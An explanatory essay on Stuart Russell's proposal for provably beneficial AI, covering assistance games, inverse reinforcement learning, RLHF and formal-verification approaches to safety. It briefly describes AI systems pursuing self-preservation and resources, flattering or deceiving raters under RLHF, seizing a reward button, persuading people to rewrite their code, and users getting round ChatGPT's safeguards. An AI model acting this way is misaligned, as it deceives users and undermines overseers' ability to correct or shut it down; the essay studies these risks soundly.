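# Can AI be made provably beneficial? Learning human preferences, combining many people's, and the limits of proof

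## What "provably beneficial" means and the ideas it rests on

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, has proposed building AI that is provably beneficial. A system is provably beneficial if a theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that it leaves people at least as well off, by their own preferences, as they would be without it. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, gave Russell more than $5.5 million to set up a research centre at Berkeley to work towards such systems (Conn, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*).

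### The King Midas problem

For most of its history, AI research has followed what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. The objective may be a goal to reach, a cost to keep low or a reward to accumulate. But people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. King Midas asked that whatever he touched should turn to gold, and his food, drink and relatives turned to gold too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up. The robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

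When designers or owners leave something out of a machine's instructions, a weak machine may be only a nuisance, but a more capable one can do much more damage. Conn describes a robot vacuum cleaner that smears a kitten's mess across the living room, then imagines a far more capable household robot that cooks the cat because its owner asked for a high-protein dinner and forgot to buy meat.

When a machine had the wrong objective, people could switch it off, correct the objective and try again. Russell (2019) argues in *Human Compatible* that this remedy weakens as machines improve. A machine can achieve almost any fixed objective more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a good enough plan will include steps to secure both. Russell's slides for a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, include the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume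 that the machine is malicious or conscious. But it is about optimal plans, and doesn't show how closely a given trained system follows one.

### Three principles

Russell's answer is to stop giving machines fixed objectives of their own. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles, which he means as guidance for researchers and not as laws for a machine to obey:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
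2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here include everything you care about, arbitrarily far into the future. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might go on to lead, your preferences would be whatever determined which life you would rather have. Russell means your own preferences, and does not want engineers to install an ideal set of values. His earlier slides said "human values", but he later changed the word because many listeners thought he was proposing that somebody put moral values into machines, which is close to the mistake he wants to avoid.

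The first principle gives the machine no reason to preserve itself except where its survival is useful to someone. Russell relies on the uncertainty in the second principle for control. A machine still estimating its objective can treat a person shouting "stop" as evidence about that objective, while a machine that takes its objective to be complete and correct has no reason to listen. The third principle ties preferences to observable behaviour, which Russell interprets broadly. *If We Succeed* counts commands, requests, permissions, inaction, the objects people make and the institutions they live under. Russell suggests that a preference with no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably not be a preference at all.

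### The tools, in one small example

In a toy case from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ (theta) to her, where θ is a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Her reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, is then θ times the number of paperclips plus (1 − θ) times the number of staples. She can make two items in her turn. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each in its turn.

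If the robot's designers knew θ and put it in the program, the robot would face a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, the stock of supplies and whose turn it is), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Solving an MDP means finding the policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) with the highest expected total reward. In the office, ninety paperclips are worth 90θ and the mixed batch is worth 50 for any θ, so the robot should make only paperclips if θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and the mixed batch in between.

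Under Russell's second principle, the robot does not know θ. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, an MDP whose decision-maker cannot see the whole state. It must instead keep a belief, a set of probabilities over what it cannot see. Russell writes in *Uncertain Learning Agents* that this is perhaps the main reason intelligent agents need memory. The probabilities the robot holds before any evidence arrives are its prior. If the prior makes every value of θ equally likely, the average is ½, so 90 paperclips have an expected worth of 45 and the robot does best by choosing the mixed batch, worth 50.

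Now the person takes her turn and makes two paperclips. The robot revises its prior by Bayesian updating, which means multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If she always makes the item she values more, her choice rules out every θ below ½, and the remaining values average ¾. Ninety paperclips now have an expected worth of 67.5, so the robot should make them.

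If she had not taken a turn, the designers could have replaced the robot's uncertainty with a fixed θ of ½ with no loss. Russell makes the general point that uncertainty about an objective makes no difference in a decision problem unless further evidence about the objective can still arrive. His proposal therefore depends on people continuing to supply evidence while the machine runs.

The robot's inference also depended on a human model, which is an assumption about how what people want relates to what they do. Changing the human model can change the answer, even when the prior and the observation stay the same. If the person makes the item she values less four times in ten, from haste or inattention, the same two paperclips raise the average θ only to 0.55. Ninety paperclips are then worth 49.5, and the robot should stay with the mixed batch.

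Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and learns behaviour that collects more of them. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a θ of 0.6 and a θ of 0.9 both produce two paperclips. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir cast IRL as Bayesian updating, which gives a probability distribution over reward functions, as in the office example, instead of a single best guess.

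If a robot adopted the reward function it inferred from a person as its own, then after watching someone drink coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. They treat the person and the robot as two players in one game, now usually called an assistance game, in which the person can teach and the robot can ask questions.

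Companies that sell chat assistants use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters look at pairs of answers and pick the better one. In the office example, the person would look at pairs of piles and point to the better one. Developers then train a network, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will favour, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. Like IRL, RLHF learns a reward from people instead of requiring someone to write it down. But RLHF usually treats the fitted reward model as a fixed objective for the training that follows, which is the arrangement Russell set out to replace.

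### What a proof can cover

In the office example, it can be proved that the person is no worse off with the robot than without it, whatever the robot does. Neither θ nor 1 − θ is ever negative, and neither is the number of paperclips or staples, so nothing the robot makes can lower her reward. The theorem is sound, but the model contains no filing cabinet, so the theorem doesn't rule out harm to her from the robot melting down a real one for wire.

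"Provable" is always conditional in this way. It depends on models of the person (how wishes lead to behaviour), the world (what actions bring about) and the machine (what it actually computes). In *Human Compatible*, Russell acknowledges this and compares the assumptions to the rigid beam of structural engineering, an idealisation that never bends. Calculations based on it work for steel as long as the forces would bend a real beam only slightly. Under heavy compression, a small bend leads to a larger one, and the engineer has to start again with a flexible beam. The theorems about beneficial machines mostly assume a rational human. Russell thinks this is probably a much worse approximation than the rigid beam, and its limits are much less well understood.

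A model of the machine can fail too. Cryptographers have proved many communication protocols secure, but attackers have still recovered passwords by listening to the keyboard or measuring the voltage on the power line. The proofs had modeled a physical process as purely digital. Russell sees a similar problem for AI. Even if designers prove that a learning program cannot overwrite its own code, it might still learn to persuade a person to rewrite the code.

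The slides give a modest version of the theorem, that the person is better off with the robot than without it. *Human Compatible* sketches a stronger one, in which the machine's behaviour would, with very high probability, come very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve, however intelligent its components became. The guarantee has to be probabilistic because a machine that learns can reason well and still be wrong. If a roulette ball lands on zero forty times in a row, for example, the machine may reasonably conclude that the table is rigged, but there is a tiny chance that it isn't. Russell calls the phrase "provably beneficial" "an aspiration rather than a promise", and says that researchers are a long way from proving the stronger kind of theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

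### Four questions inside "feasible"

People who disagree about whether all this is feasible are often answering different questions.

One question is whether a machine can learn what a person wants. In the office example, it had to learn only a single number, but preferences in Russell's sense range over whole lives. People act on their preferences imperfectly, so their actions can mislead the machine. A chess player may blunder while trying to win, but a machine that assumed she played perfectly would conclude that she wanted to lose. Preferences also change with experience, and the machine itself may change them.

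Even a machine that had learned enough about human preferences would still have to work out what to do. A robot with three options can compare them all, but there is good reason to think that no physical machine could play perfect Go in a practical amount of time, and daily life is harder than Go. Russell's stronger theorem therefore requires the best achievable behaviour rather than optimal behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best joint behaviour in an assistance game reduces to solving a POMDP, which is far easier than the general problem of coordinating two agents with private information. They add that POMDPs are still hard to solve.

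A robot that serves many people must also weigh their preferences against each other. Suppose three colleagues share the supply cupboard, and two care only for paperclips and one only for staples. Ninety paperclips give a total reward of 180 but leave the third colleague with nothing she wants, while the mixed batch gives each of them 50, for a total of 150. Observing the three for longer won't tell the robot which to choose. *Human Compatible* describes machines that hold a separate model of the preferences of each of the billions of people on Earth, and proposes treating everyone equally as a first approximation. But somebody still has to decide what equal treatment requires when the option with the highest total reward doesn't share it most evenly. *Is 'provably beneficial' AI possible?*, an account of a talk by Russell from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency,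 concedes that communities and stakeholders would have to agree on what the preferences might be.

Finally, a theorem may be true but describe a machine that nobody has built. The results about assistance games concern a program that has an explicit prior over reward functions, updates it correctly, and acts well on the result. Today's language models are neural networks trained to predict text and then adjusted, often by RLHF. Nobody can identify in them a prior over the user's reward function in a form that a proof could use. The assumption about the machine therefore fails for these systems, whether or not the assumptions about people hold.

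Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these difficulties. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others from the Berkeley group think that machines that learn what people want by assisting them are the right foundation, and that theorists can relax the unrealistic assumptions step by step. Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and David Dalrymple would rather prove narrower things, for instance that a system never takes any action on a forbidden list. AI companies rely mostly on testing and documented arguments for safety, without proof. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that no general guarantee of alignment is possible. Tan Zhi-Xuan and several co-authors argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for an AI system.

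## The case for machines that learn what people want by assisting them

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016, people who worried about advanced AI were also discussing a simpler plan. Developers would gather a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use IRL to recover a reward function that represents human values, and then train a machine to maximise that function with reinforcement learning. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on assistance at the time, calls this a very naive sketch and says people recognised many problems with it.

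One problem with standard IRL is that the machine only watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently while a robot looks on is an inefficient way to teach the robot to make it. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps, showed it where the spare coffee is, and told it what to do if the pot has sat on the hot plate too long. It could also ask what the button with the steam symbol does and make a few bad cups under supervision. Standard IRL leaves out this teaching, questioning and practice because it assumes that the person is simply getting the task done as well as she can.

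### The definition of an assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, and these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set A of actions for the person and a set B of actions for the machine;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a, b), which give the chance of each next state s′ when the person does a and the machine does b in state s;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function r(s, a, b; θ) that depends on which θ in Θ is the true one;
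- a prior P₀(s, θ) over the starting state and the reward parameter;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Before play begins, a random draw from P₀ fixes the starting state and θ. Only the person sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice, and receive the same reward r. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted total reward.

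The list doesn't mention teaching, asking or learning. Good solutions include them because they raise the shared reward, so designers don't have to add them as separate goals. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own, and employers have to design incentives around them. In an assistance game, the machine's only objective is the shared reward, and it can go wrong only through ignorance of θ. This is a strong assumption, because developers who train a neural network on a reward they know exactly still can't be sure that the network will end up pursuing it.

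Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved three things about these games. First, each game reduces to a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, each a pair of a world state and a θ. When two agents each have private information, each usually has to reason about everything the other might have seen. Here the only private information is θ, and the machine needs to remember nothing about the past except its current belief about θ. Second, once the person has stopped acting and no more evidence can arrive, the machine does best by acting as if θ equaled its average under that belief, which is how the robot in the office example chose what to make. The third result concerns the person, and the office example proves it.

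### Why an expert is not the best teacher

In the office, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Russell sets θ at 0.49 in his slides, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00.

But the robot is watching. It starts with every θ equally likely and assumes that she will make whatever she values most. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below ½, with an average of ¼, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that she is indifferent, since only a person with θ at exactly ½ would have no reason to favour one item, and it makes the mixed batch. At θ = 0.49 her options therefore come out as follows:

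| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

She should make one of each. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's.

The same reasoning gives the values of θ at which she should switch. Making two paperclips brings her 2θ on her turn and 90θ on the robot's, for a total of 92θ. Making one of each brings 1 and then 50, for a total of 51 whatever θ is. Two paperclips are therefore better when 92θ is greater than 51, so when θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). By symmetry, two staples are better when θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). Between these values, she should make one of each.

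If the robot works out that she is behaving like this, it infers from two paperclips that θ lies between 0.554 and 1, averaging about 0.777, so it still makes 90 paperclips. From one of each, it infers that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, averaging ½, so it still makes the mixed batch. Neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

This proves the third theorem, that even when a machine expects expert demonstrations, giving one may not be the person's best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption behind ordinary IRL, because those users will choose demonstrations that teach the machine quickly over ones that earn the most reward.

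Teaching adds 4.08 to the total for the person with θ at 0.49, but it adds little for most people. Averaged over all values of θ, her total would be 51.5 if the robot ignored her and always made the mixed batch, and 69 if it watched her act as an expert. The average is 69.27 in the equilibrium, and would be 69.28 if she could tell the robot her θ. Nearly all the benefit in this example comes from the robot watching her and then acting for her. Teaching helps people who are close to indifferent, because their expert behaviour would give the robot an exaggerated idea of what they want.

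The equilibrium also depends on a shared convention. If the robot took two staples to mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips to mean "make staples", a person who knew this and wanted paperclips would make two staples. Again, neither player could gain by changing alone, although both would earn slightly less than under the natural code. The theorems describe the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players with matching policies, since one is human, and they leave the problem of reaching a convention to later work.

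### A test with simulated teachers

For problems larger than the office example, nobody can work out the best demonstration by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximate method and tested it on a robot moving around a grid. The reward on each square depended on its position relative to 3 or 10 fixed points, and θ gave the weight of each point. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then restarted from a random position and had to collect reward on its own.

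A simulated expert headed straight for the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. The instructive teacher chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) counts the features the path passes through and φ_θ is the count the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with her θ. The first term is the reward she collects on the way. The second is a penalty for paths that would give the robot the wrong impression, and η sets how heavily it counts. In the illustrated case this teacher visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate came out much closer to the truth.

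The instructive teacher beat the expert on every measure across 500 randomly drawn values of θ. One measure was regret, the reward the robot missed by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. A further experiment varied how competent the robot expected its teacher to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, it cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that would have produced the same path.

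The experiment used a simulated teacher who knew both her own θ and the learner's algorithm. It therefore shows that teaching helps when the teacher understands the learner, but not whether people would teach this way. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later extended the results to games with more actions and more possible rewards, without assuming that the person is rational. They found that the person taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly.

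### Assistance compared with reward learning

RLHF is a form of reward learning, in which one process estimates the reward and another acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, attribute the advantages of assistance to this difference. The machine can weigh what it would learn from an action against the action's drawbacks, and it can make plans that depend on evidence it hasn't yet received.

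This gives the robot a reason to ask questions and a reason to stop. Before the person in the office has done anything, the robot's best choice is the mixed batch, worth 50. If it could ask for θ and get a true answer, its batch would be worth 67.8 on average, so it should ask unless the interruption would do her more than 17.8 in harm. Once it has seen her make two paperclips as an expert would, making 90 paperclips is worth 67.5 on average, and asking for θ would add less than 0.3. A chat assistant trained by RLHF may also ask for clarification, but it learns to do so only to the extent that raters prefer answers containing questions.

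Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to be cautious. Engineers typically train programs that label photographs as though every mistake were equally bad, yet labelling a person as a gorilla is far worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. Russell would instead give the program a prior over how bad each mistake is. It would then label the photographs where no plausible mistake is very bad, answer "don't know" for others, and ask people about the mistakes whose severity it is least sure of.

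Russell argues that a machine can be very unsure of what people want and still get things done, because a request is itself evidence of what they want. When a person asks for coffee, the robot learns that coffee is worth more to her than it would otherwise have assumed, other things being equal. It may still have no idea how much she values the vase in the hall or the neighbour's lawn, but that doesn't matter as long as it leaves them as they are. Leaving things alone is usually safe, because people have been arranging the world to suit themselves for a long time, and its present state already reflects much of what they want. This approach works less well for tasks that require changing a great deal.

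The advantage most relevant to today's chatbots concerns deception. Under RLHF, a language model can earn more reward for a pleasing falsehood than for the truth if raters enjoy flattery or can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Russell told the Estonian science site ERR Novaator, in *TI pioneer*, that current chatbots flatter for this reason, and that the remedy is a machine that is never completely certain of its objective. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists incentives to deceive among the key drawbacks of RLHF that assistance games resolve.

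In an assistance game, approval has no value in itself to the machine. Russell, in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, treats a reward signal as a human action that provides "information not reward". A thumbs-up is evidence about θ. If the machine tricks someone into giving one, θ doesn't change and the evidence becomes unreliable. For the same reason, the machine has no incentive to seize control of its reward button and press it for ever.

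However, this depends on the human model. If a machine assumes that raters always recognise a correct answer, when they often don't, it will take their approval of a flattering falsehood as evidence that they want falsehoods, and will supply more. The definition of an assistance game also allows a lie that actually raises the person's reward, and a well-informed machine might sometimes find one when it deals with someone who reasons badly. The comparison is also between an ideal assistant and RLHF as companies practise it. Companies can collect new feedback and retrain their reward models, which restores some of the back-and-forth that a single round of RLHF lacks.

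The robot's model of the person matters even more when she is still finding out what she wants. The definition assumes she sees θ at the start, but people often discover their tastes by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who faces a set of options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines, and learns about each by choosing it. The robot sees her choices but not the payoffs, and can step in to choose for her. In simulations, a robot with a correct model of how she learned helped with all four imperfect learning methods tested. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences and only made occasional mistakes could leave her worse off than she would have been without help, even though it was trying to maximise her reward.

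Russell also objects to the stage before RLHF, when developers train a network to imitate human text. Assistance games by definition rule out a robot that learns from a coffee drinker to want coffee for itself, but Russell thinks that language models make this mistake on a huge scale. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he called them "imitation humans" and said that they are likely to acquire the objectives of the people who wrote the text, who want to be rich, stay alive and gain power. He told a meeting in New Delhi that training on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe" and that adding safety afterwards doesn't work, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). In his view, then, better feedback won't be enough to repair these systems. But a network that can describe what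 people want need not want those things itself, and how far language models take on the motives of the people they imitate is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theory of assistance games.

### Why Russell calls perfect alignment unattainable

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell said, "I think it's about time," in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) gives a longer account of his remarks. Russell said that he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People have come to think that the only solution is to build perfectly aligned machines, which know exactly what people want and help them get it, and he considers this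 unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run on its own.

Russell's programme never required a perfectly aligned machine, though the headline makes it sound as though he has abandoned it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he already held that nobody could include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function, or even know what the right ones are. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that because people can't necessarily articulate their values and needs, they should build machines that respond to those values and needs "whatever they are". He had also objected to how other people used the word "alignment". In *Human-Compatible AI*, the editor Nathan Gardels reports that Russell thought one of Gardels's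 essays had attacked a strawman version of it.

The office example shows how a machine can be useful without this kind of knowledge. When the person makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot learns only that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, which doesn't tell it whether she prefers paperclips or staples. But the mixed batch is the best thing it could make for every θ in that range, so knowing θ more precisely wouldn't let it help her more.

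Russell's objection to treating alignment as a one-off process follows from his second principle, because a machine that believed it was perfectly aligned would have no reason to ask questions or let people switch it off.

In January 2026 he was still asking for proof. He said that companies building superintelligent systems should have to prove that those systems are safe and benefit people, though he admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI (interview in Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026). A theorem that a person is better off with a machine than without it doesn't require the machine to know exactly what she wants.

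The claims for this approach have become somewhat more modest, though. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues presented their game as a formal definition of the "value alignment problem", and ended by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". A machine that fully converged would end up perfectly aligned. This is conceivable in the formal game because it contains a single θ that never changes and that the person knows from the start. Real people have no single, fixed goal that they fully know. According to InternetUA, Russell says it is extremely hard to turn the wish for AI to benefit people into a precise mathematical goal. Assistance games make that task easier because designers can spread a prior over many possible goals instead of choosing one. But designers still have to specify the set of possible goals, Θ, and a human model, and if Θ leaves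 out something a person cares about, the machine can't learn it however much the person teaches it.

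## The case for proving narrower safety properties, or testing without proof

Some researchers would rather prove something narrower than that an assistant benefits people. For instance, they might prove that a machine never enters a certain room, a property that can be stated without a theory of human preferences. Most AI companies train a model on feedback and written principles, test it, monitor it in use and fix what goes wrong, without relying on proof.

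*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan for proving narrower safety properties. The plan also allows for the broader proof sought by Russell, a co-author, since a developer could try to prove that an assistant is beneficial within an assistance game. But a developer who can't specify what people want can still specify that a DNA synthesiser must not make certain pathogens, and prove that it won't.

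### World model, specification and verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. One is the world model, a mathematical description of what happens when the AI system acts. It has to include every future effect that bears on the safety property, and where the truth is uncertain, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. Engineers can write such a model by hand for an aircraft controller, but for something as complicated as an economy, a machine would have to learn or write it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model by how much safety they would provide. Simulators that nobody can look inside rank near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models verified against the laws of physics rank higher still.

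The specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. Unlike many reward functions, it must be possible to satisfy completely. A robot rewarded for each paperclip can always gain by making another, while a robot that must keep out of a room has nothing more to gain once it is outside. This matters because a machine that optimizes any measure hard tends to find cases where the measure differs from what people intended. The highest-ranked specification would encode everything people might want in every context, which brings back the problem that narrower proofs avoid.

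The verifier checks the system against the specification, given the world model. It may produce a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper bound on the chance that it will. Ordinary testing counts as a weak verifier, because it doesn't show how much remains unchecked.

OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a clean test record can mislead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

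They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for modelling a system before relying on it, but weaker evidence for proof, because structural engineers estimate how much load a bridge will bear and then add a safety margin.

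### A proof about a filing cabinet

Suppose the robot that makes paperclips has a cutter, and its owner worries that it will cut up the filing cabinet for wire. The robot runs on a straight track, with the cabinet at the 500-centimetre mark. The cutter reaches 50 centimetres ahead, so the specification is that the robot's position, x, never exceeds 450. In the world model, the robot starts at 0, its sensor reads x correctly, and a command to roll d centimetres moves it between d − 2 and d + 2 because the wheels slip.

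A neural network chooses the commands. Nobody needs to understand the network, because a short program checks each command and passes it on only if x + d + 2 is at most 450. Otherwise the robot stays where it is.

The proof goes one command at a time. The robot starts below 450. If it is at or below 450 before a command, it is still at or below 450 afterward. Either the program blocks the command and the robot doesn't move, or the program passes the command and the robot ends up no further than x + d + 2, which is at most 450. So the robot never goes past 450, whatever the network does and however long it runs.

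The proof doesn't cover a cleaner who pushes the cabinet to the 400 mark, a wet floor on which the wheels slip by 20 centimetres, or a sensor that sticks. It also doesn't rule out the robot cutting up the post or running over someone's foot, because neither is in the specification. A robot that never moves would also satisfy the specification, so the proof doesn't show whether the robot is worth having.

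If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that receives one command a second for eight hours, n is 28,800. If ε is one in a million, the owner can be about 97% confident that the robot will stay clear of the cabinet for a day, but only about 53% confident for 22 working days. These figures are minimums because the robot may still miss the cabinet when the model is wrong. The proof doesn't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it.

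People are harder to model than wheels, but Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating them in much the same way. The model lists what a person might do, without giving probabilities, and the proof has to hold for everything on the list. The owner could assume that anyone nearby may walk in any direction at up to two metres a second, and prove that the robot always stops in time. A longer list restricts the robot more. This approach would work badly for a chat assistant, because some reader could misuse almost any useful answer, so a guarantee that allowed for every possible reader would rule out nearly all useful answers.

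### Checks built into hardware

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose putting checks like the one on the robot's commands throughout the economy. They start from proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. The receiving machine checks the proof before it runs the software. They imagine chips that refuse to run code without such a proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers that check each action in the same way. A terrorist group that wanted to use AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it would then face an obstacle at every stage.

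One attraction is that people could use proofs from an AI system they don't trust at all, as long as they have read the specification and agree with it. However intelligent a machine is, it can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. People can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about large neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy. They would use networks to discover useful algorithms, then have AI rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof attached. No method can verify every possible program, but that doesn't rule out this plan, because designers can choose to build systems that are easy to verify. However, nobody has yet turned what a large language model does into such code.

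They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to write down, such as requiring valid credentials to get into a computer. Even this requirement is narrower than it sounds, because an attacker who works out a password from the sound of someone typing has valid credentials.

### Whether the world fits into the model

The best-known successes of formal verification concern software, and Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that they won't extend to what AI systems do in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could guarantee that the code was free of certain bugs, but not that the descent would go well or that the computer had no defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20%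 of the risk. If so, perfect software would be well worth having, but it would only cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson then considers a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that to predict what a new virus would do to someone, you would have to simulate the virus and the person's body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body at the start. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that this sort of proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

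A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a far more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues had made. They had proposed synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating anybody. The objection is fair, and this narrower property can still be proved. But the list won't include a virus newly designed with the help of AI, and new viruses are a large part of what people fear from AI in biology.

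Some harms may be impossible to specify as a list of forbidden outputs. A genuine photograph can mislead people if it appears with the wrong caption, so a specification against misinformation would have to cover what readers do with a chatbot's output as well as the output itself.

Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't easily tell whether her machine is the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. If she is using a chatbot over the internet, she has no way of checking. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is hardware that reveals tampering and erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it. She would then have to trust the factory that made the hardware, though one factory may be easier to inspect than every machine it has sold.

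*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates the objection that the world is too complicated to model. It argues that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. It also argues that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are right, but neither shows that the guarantee will be strong enough to be useful.

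Their most ambitious reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if a machine can predict the world well enough to do that, good enough world models must be possible. However, planning requires less knowledge of the world than proof does. A burglar needs to find only one open window, while someone proving that a house is secure has to consider every way in. The machine's knowledge may also sit in a network that nobody can read, but Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that people can audit.

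### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the effort required was reason enough not to verify most software. Tegmark and Omohundro write that people needed "gargantuan effort" to produce seL4, the core of an operating system, together with proofs of its properties. In 2026 Google DeepMind used an AI system called AlphaProof Code to prove several cryptographic guarantees of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The project took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. AlphaProof Code found no new flaws in the parts it checked. When the researchers ran it on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and couldn't complete the proofs while they remained.

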